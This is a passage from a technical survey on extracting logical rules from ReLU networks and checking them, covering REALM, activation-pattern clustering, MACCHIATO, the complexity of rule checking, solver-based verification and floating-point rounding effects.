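| Covertype | 30 | AUC | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.963 | 1.000 |

*REALM* does not report fidelity. All these scores compare predictions with the true labels, and the linear models also learn from those labels. On Bike Sharing, REALM has a root-mean-square error of 142.3 and its student has one of 90.4, so the root-mean-square difference between their predictions must be at least 51.9 rentals per hour. The student is almost as accurate as the teacher, so most of the loss comes from merging cells and refitting the linear models rather than from replacing the teacher.

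The regimes aren't especially short either. The linear models keep nearly all the features, so a full printout for California Housing would contain up to 150 equations with eight coefficients each, and the gate makes it hard to explain which equation applies. Using fewer regimes sometimes improves accuracy. On Bike Sharing, 10 regimes gave the lowest error of the settings tested, 134.7. On the other two tabular data sets, accuracy kept improving up to 200 regimes.

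In a variant, the gate itself assigns inputs to regimes, and the variant's predictions are at most 1.6% worse. A reader can then trace the whole prediction through linear formulas, but the substitute model is no closer to the original network.

### Activation patterns that match a formula

Some networks have so few cells that no merging is necessary. Picchiotti and Gori (2021), in *Clustering-Based Interpretation of Deep ReLU Network*, trained a network on ten Boolean features, of which only three mattered. The target was

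(v1 ∧ v3) ∨ (v2 ∧ ¬v3).

The network had hidden layers of four and two units and trained on 100,000 simulated examples with a penalty on the units' activity. It reached 100% accuracy. Although six units allow 64 activation patterns, only three occurred:

| Group | Settings of v1, v2, v3 | Class | Matching term |
|---|---|---|---|
| All units inactive | 000, 001, 011, 100 | 0 | none |
| One first-layer unit and both second-layer units active | 101, 111 | 1 | v1 ∧ v3 |
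| A different first-layer unit and both second-layer units active | 010, 110 | 1 | v2 ∧ ¬v3 |

The affine maps fit this reading. In the group for v1 ∧ v3, the weight on v1 is positive and the weight on v2 is zero, while in the group for v2 ∧ ¬v3, the weight on v2 is positive and the weight on v1 is zero.

These groups are the network's own cells, so rules based on them are exact. A sample of 100,000 uniformly random examples would almost certainly include all 1,024 possible inputs. But the groups miss one prime implicant, v1 ∧ v2, which covers inputs from both class-1 cells.

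The match between cells and terms depended on the activity penalty used in training. Without it, the network still solved the task but had eight cells, one for each setting of v1, v2 and v3. Picchiotti and Gori conclude that the network had found a less abstract solution. Minimising the eight rules would give the same formula, so the penalty affects how readable the cells are but not which formula one can extract from them.

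On real data the cells were less informative. Picchiotti and Gori used the same design to predict, with 77% accuracy, who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and again found three groups. One group, with 4% of the passengers, contained only third-class men, whom the network always predicted to die. Another, with 16%, contained only first-class women, whom it always predicted to survive. The other 80% were in a mixed group, where the prediction depends on the affine map.

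### Dropping rules

Dropping a rule is exact if other rules for the same class cover all its inputs. Many methods use accuracy as the test instead. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie approximate a network with a decision tree and turn the tree into rules. On a breast-cancer data set, this gave 14 rules with 89% accuracy, compared with 94% for the network. They then tried removing each rule, each pair and each triple, which took 469 experiments. Removing one of the rules lowered accuracy to 36%, while removing one of the triples raised it to 92%. Their final list has four rules and is also 92% accurate.

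That accuracy is a poor measure of fidelity. If the rules misclassify 8% of test cases and the network misclassifies 6%, they disagree on at least 2% of cases and at most 14%. The minimum occurs when the rules misclassify every case the network does, and the maximum when they have no errors in common. Alsowail and colleagues acknowledge that the tree only approximates the network, and they define fidelity separately.

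The ways of shortening a description compare as follows:

| Step | Preserves the class | Preserves y |
|---|---|---|
| Merging neighbouring cells with the same affine map | yes | yes |
| Merging pure cells of the same class | yes | no |
| Merging cells under a threshold function that fits every input | yes | no |
| Dropping a rule whose inputs other rules of its class cover | yes | not applicable |
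| Fitting an approximate linear model to a group of cells | not guaranteed | no |
| Dropping rules to improve accuracy | not guaranteed | not applicable |

### Learning the formula before the network

Another approach is to learn a short formula first and build the network from it, so that there is nothing to extract. In *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, from September 2026, Ghoukasian and Kratsios present an algorithm of this kind called MACCHIATO. It receives some rows of a truth table and builds a circuit in stages, beginning with the constant 0:

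1. Mark the rows that the current circuit gets wrong.
2. Estimate each input's influence. Among observed pairs of rows that differ only in that input, this is the fraction in which exactly one row is marked.
3. Keep the K most influential inputs. For each setting of these inputs, take a majority vote on whether the rows are marked. Ties and unobserved settings count as "don't care".
4. Use Espresso to find a short DNF for the result, and combine it with the circuit by "exclusive or", which reverses the circuit's answer wherever the DNF is true.

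Espresso never receives more than K inputs at a time, so the method avoids minimising a table with 2^n rows. The limit can also prevent it from finding the right formula. Suppose the method receives all 16 rows of the example network's truth table and K is at most 3. The first stage returns x1, which is correct on every row except 0100 and 1111. In later stages, every setting of three or fewer inputs covers at least two rows, and no more than half of them are wrong. Wrong rows are therefore never in the majority, so the method makes no corrections and the circuit remains correct on only 14 of the 16 rows. With K = 4, the first stage gives the exact function.

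The finished circuit becomes a ReLU network gate by gate. If s is the sum of r bits, then:

- their AND is ReLU(s − r + 1) − ReLU(s − r)
- their OR is ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1)
- their exclusive or is s − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − …, with r terms in all.

For n inputs, P terms and M stages, the network has five layers after the input, with widths 2n, 2P, 2M, M and 1. Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove that it agrees with the circuit on every binary input. The certificate consists of the list of formulas and a record of which units implement which gate.

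A separate guarantee concerns whether the circuit is right about rows it has not seen. Let T be the number of random examples, and suppose the errors left at each stage depend on at most S inputs, with S no larger than K. If the influence estimates are accurate and clearly separate the relevant inputs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the fraction of wrong rows is at most

C √( m(2^S + S ln(en/S) + ln(m/δ)) / T ),

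where m is the maximum number of stages and C is an unspecified constant. The proof also assumes fresh examples at each stage, although the practical algorithm reuses them. The bound shows that the number of examples needed grows with 2^S instead of 2^n, but it is loose. With n = 15, S = 8, T = 1,000, one stage and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.52, while the measured error in a test of this size was 0.7%.

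The tests used random functions of a few relevant inputs and averaged accuracy over 20 runs. These four settings show the range of results:

| Inputs | Relevant inputs | K | Examples | MACCHIATO | Espresso alone | ReLU network trained normally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 99.3% | 83.9% | 72.7% |
| 12 | 8 | 6 | 500 | 79.8% | 77.8% | 72.1% |
| 23 | 8 | 6 | 4,000 | 60.7% | 100% | 93.2% |
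| 20 | 8 | 6 | all 1,048,576 | 91.8% | no result in three hours | 100% |

MACCHIATO works best when K is large enough to include every relevant input and examples are scarce. With 23 inputs and 4,000 examples, few observed rows differ in only one input, so the influence estimates are poor. In the last setting, MACCHIATO had the complete truth table and still got 8% of the tested rows wrong after about 14 minutes, while ordinary training reached 100% accuracy in eight seconds. The certificate proves which function the network computes, but that function may still be the wrong one.

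Ghoukasian and Kratsios suggest that the network could also be a starting point for further training, but warn that unrestricted fine-tuning may not preserve the certificate. Even a small change can break it. For example, the unit ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b". If training moves its bias from −1 to −0.4, the unit outputs 0.6 when only one input is on, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it computes "a or b". After fine-tuning, one has to extract or check the rules again, as for any other network.

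Benamira and colleagues keep ordinary training but restrict the architecture. Each filter in their truth-table networks receives at most nine bits and outputs one bit, so its truth table has at most 512 rows and Quine–McCluskey can turn it into a DNF. A weighted vote of these rules determines the class. Treating impossible input combinations as "don't care" shortens the rules without changing the prediction for any input that can occur, whereas merging filters with nearly identical or nearly opposite truth tables changes some predictions. Together, the two steps reduced the total size of the rules for the Adult data from 909 to 673, while accuracy fell from 84.6% to 84.2%.

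### Three questions about a set of rules

Wurm's work on checking extracted rules covers four types: propositional, oblique, M-of-N and monotonicity rules. The first three have the form "if the input satisfies this condition, the output satisfies that one". Propositional rules set limits on individual input variables, as the terms of a DNF do. Oblique rules use weighted sums of the variables, like the inequalities of a cell. M-of-N rules require at least, at most or exactly M of N conditions to be true. Monotonicity rules compare two inputs; an example is the rule that switching x1 on never moves an input out of class 1.

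Wurm asks whether the rules hold for a given network, whether they are consistent, meaning that some network could obey them all, and whether they are exhaustive, meaning that they leave at most one possible output for every input. For ReLU networks with real-valued inputs, the answers are:

| Rule type | Do they hold? | Are they consistent? | Are they exhaustive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
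| Oblique | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
| M-of-N | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard | co-NP-hard |
| Monotonicity | co-NP-complete | always | never |

"Co-NP-hard" means at least as hard as any co-NP-complete problem. The last row has two trivial entries because a network with constant output obeys every monotonicity rule, whatever the constant is. Checking whether a monotonicity rule holds is not trivial. Wurm reduces it to checking an oblique rule by running two copies of the network on inputs x and x′ and adding the condition x ≤ x′.

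Checking a rule is in co-NP because, whenever a rule fails, there is a short proof that it does. The proof gives the activation pattern of an input where the rule fails and states which side of each of the rule's inequalities that input lies on. These define linear conditions, and linear programming can quickly confirm that they have a solution. For binary inputs, the input itself is enough, since it can be checked by running the network on it.

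To show that checking is at least this hard, Wurm turns a formula into a network and a single rule. The formula has q clauses of three literals each. Let f(z) = ReLU(ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1)), which leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged and cuts off anything outside that range. The network has these parts:

- For each variable, f(2xi − 1) represents xi and f(1 − 2xi) represents ¬xi. At most one of the two is positive.
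- For each clause, f of the sum of its three literals represents the clause.
- The output is ReLU(sum of the clauses − (q − 1)).

The rule is that if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1. If an assignment satisfies the formula, all q clauses equal 1 at that binary input, so the output is q − (q − 1) = 1 and the rule fails. If no assignment satisfies it, rounding each coordinate of any input in the cube to 0 or 1 makes some clause false. That clause's literals are all 0 at the original input, because a literal is positive there only if rounding makes it true. The clause therefore contributes 0 and the others at most 1 each, so their sum is at most q − 1 and the output is 0. Thus the rule holds exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment.

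The four clauses x1 ∨ x2, x1 ∨ ¬x2, ¬x1 ∨ x2 and ¬x1 ∨ ¬x2 can't all be true. At the input (0.9, 0.2), the literals x1 and ¬x2 have the values 0.8 and 0.6, and the other two are 0. The clauses then have the values 0.8, 1, 0 and 0.6, which add up to 2.4. This is less than 3, so the output is 0. Without the third clause, the input (1, 0) makes all the remaining clauses 1, and the output is 3 − 2 = 1, which breaks the rule.

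The proof also works if the inputs are binary, since a satisfying assignment is a corner of the cube. Checking consistency, however, becomes easy for DNF rules on binary inputs. A class-1 term and a class-0 term conflict unless one contains a literal and the other its negation, so comparing every such pair is enough. The example network has four terms for each class, and none of the 16 pairs conflict. Checking that the terms together cover every input is still co-NP-complete in general. In the example, the terms for each class cover eight inputs, so together they cover all 16 inputs.

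Rules can pass both tests and still be wrong, so only a comparison with the network can show whether they are correct. For example, swapping the class labels on all eight terms would leave the rules consistent and exhaustive, but with a fidelity of 0.

### Searching for a counterexample

The simplest check runs the network and the rules on every admissible input and lists the disagreements. With 30 binary variables and 100 million evaluations per second, this takes about 11 seconds. When there are too many inputs to enumerate, random testing can find common errors but can't prove that the rules always match the network. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that infers rules from the activations of hidden units, offers this weaker, statistical kind of validation.

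Mixed-integer programming, with the inputs restricted to 0 or 1, can provide a proof without visiting every input. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that describing a network as a union of polyhedra is convenient for optimisation problems like these. To check a class-1 DNF, one solves two kinds of problem:

1. For each term, find the smallest y among the inputs that satisfy it. If it is positive, the term guarantees class 1.
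2. Find the largest y among the inputs that satisfy no term. If it is at most 0, the formula hasn't missed any class-1 input.

For the example's formula, the minimum y is 0.25 for each of the four terms. An input satisfies none of the terms if and only if x1 ≤ x2, x1 ≤ x3, x1 ≤ x4 and x2 ≤ x3 + x4. The largest y under these conditions is −0.25. Five small programs therefore prove that the formula is exact. Without the term x2 ∧ ¬x3 ∧ ¬x4, the last condition would disappear and the solver would return 0100, where y = 0.25. One could then use this counterexample to repair the formula and run the check again.

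A satisfiability solver can also check whether the rules match the network, if the network's arithmetic is encoded as operations on bits. The solver searches for an input that the rules and the network classify differently. If none exists, many solvers can produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Rounding near the threshold

These proofs usually assume that the network computes with real numbers. Actual networks typically use 32-bit floating-point numbers and round after every operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, consider an output unit with weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 that assigns class 1 if the weighted sum exceeds 0.6. When all three inputs are on, 64-bit arithmetic gives (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001, which means class 1. But 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6, which means class 0, so a rule that is correct for one order is wrong for the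 other.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that such differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that network verifiers produce. Different ways of speeding up the same computation can also give different outputs. ONNX, a common file format for exchanging networks, doesn't record enough detail to determine which result a given program will produce. The paper therefore treats the network as software to be verified, not just as a mathematical function.

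For a small network with binary inputs, comparing the rounding error with the smallest absolute value of y is often enough to rule out the problem. Multiplying a weight by 0 or 1 is exact, so in the first layer only the additions cause errors. Adding a bias to 20 weighted inputs in 32-bit arithmetic causes an error of at most about 20 × 6 × 10^−8 times the sum of their absolute values. If that sum is 10, the error is at most about 0.00001. Later layers multiply this error by their weights and add rounding errors of their own.

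Rounding can put a hidden unit on the wrong side of its threshold, which changes the activation pattern but barely changes y. For example, if the unit's pre-activation should be −0.000001 but is computed as 0.000001, the unit outputs 0.000001 instead of 0. The class can change only if y is close to 0. In the example network, y is always at least 0.25 away from 0, and every number in the calculation has an exact binary representation, so rounding can't affect any class.

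Integer-programming solvers also use floating-point arithmetic and accept small constraint violations, often up to about 10^−6, so a minimum of 0.25 is convincing but a minimum of 10^−9 is not. In close cases, the best check is to run the deployed program on the inputs with the smallest |y|, and to repeat this whenever the software library or hardware changes.
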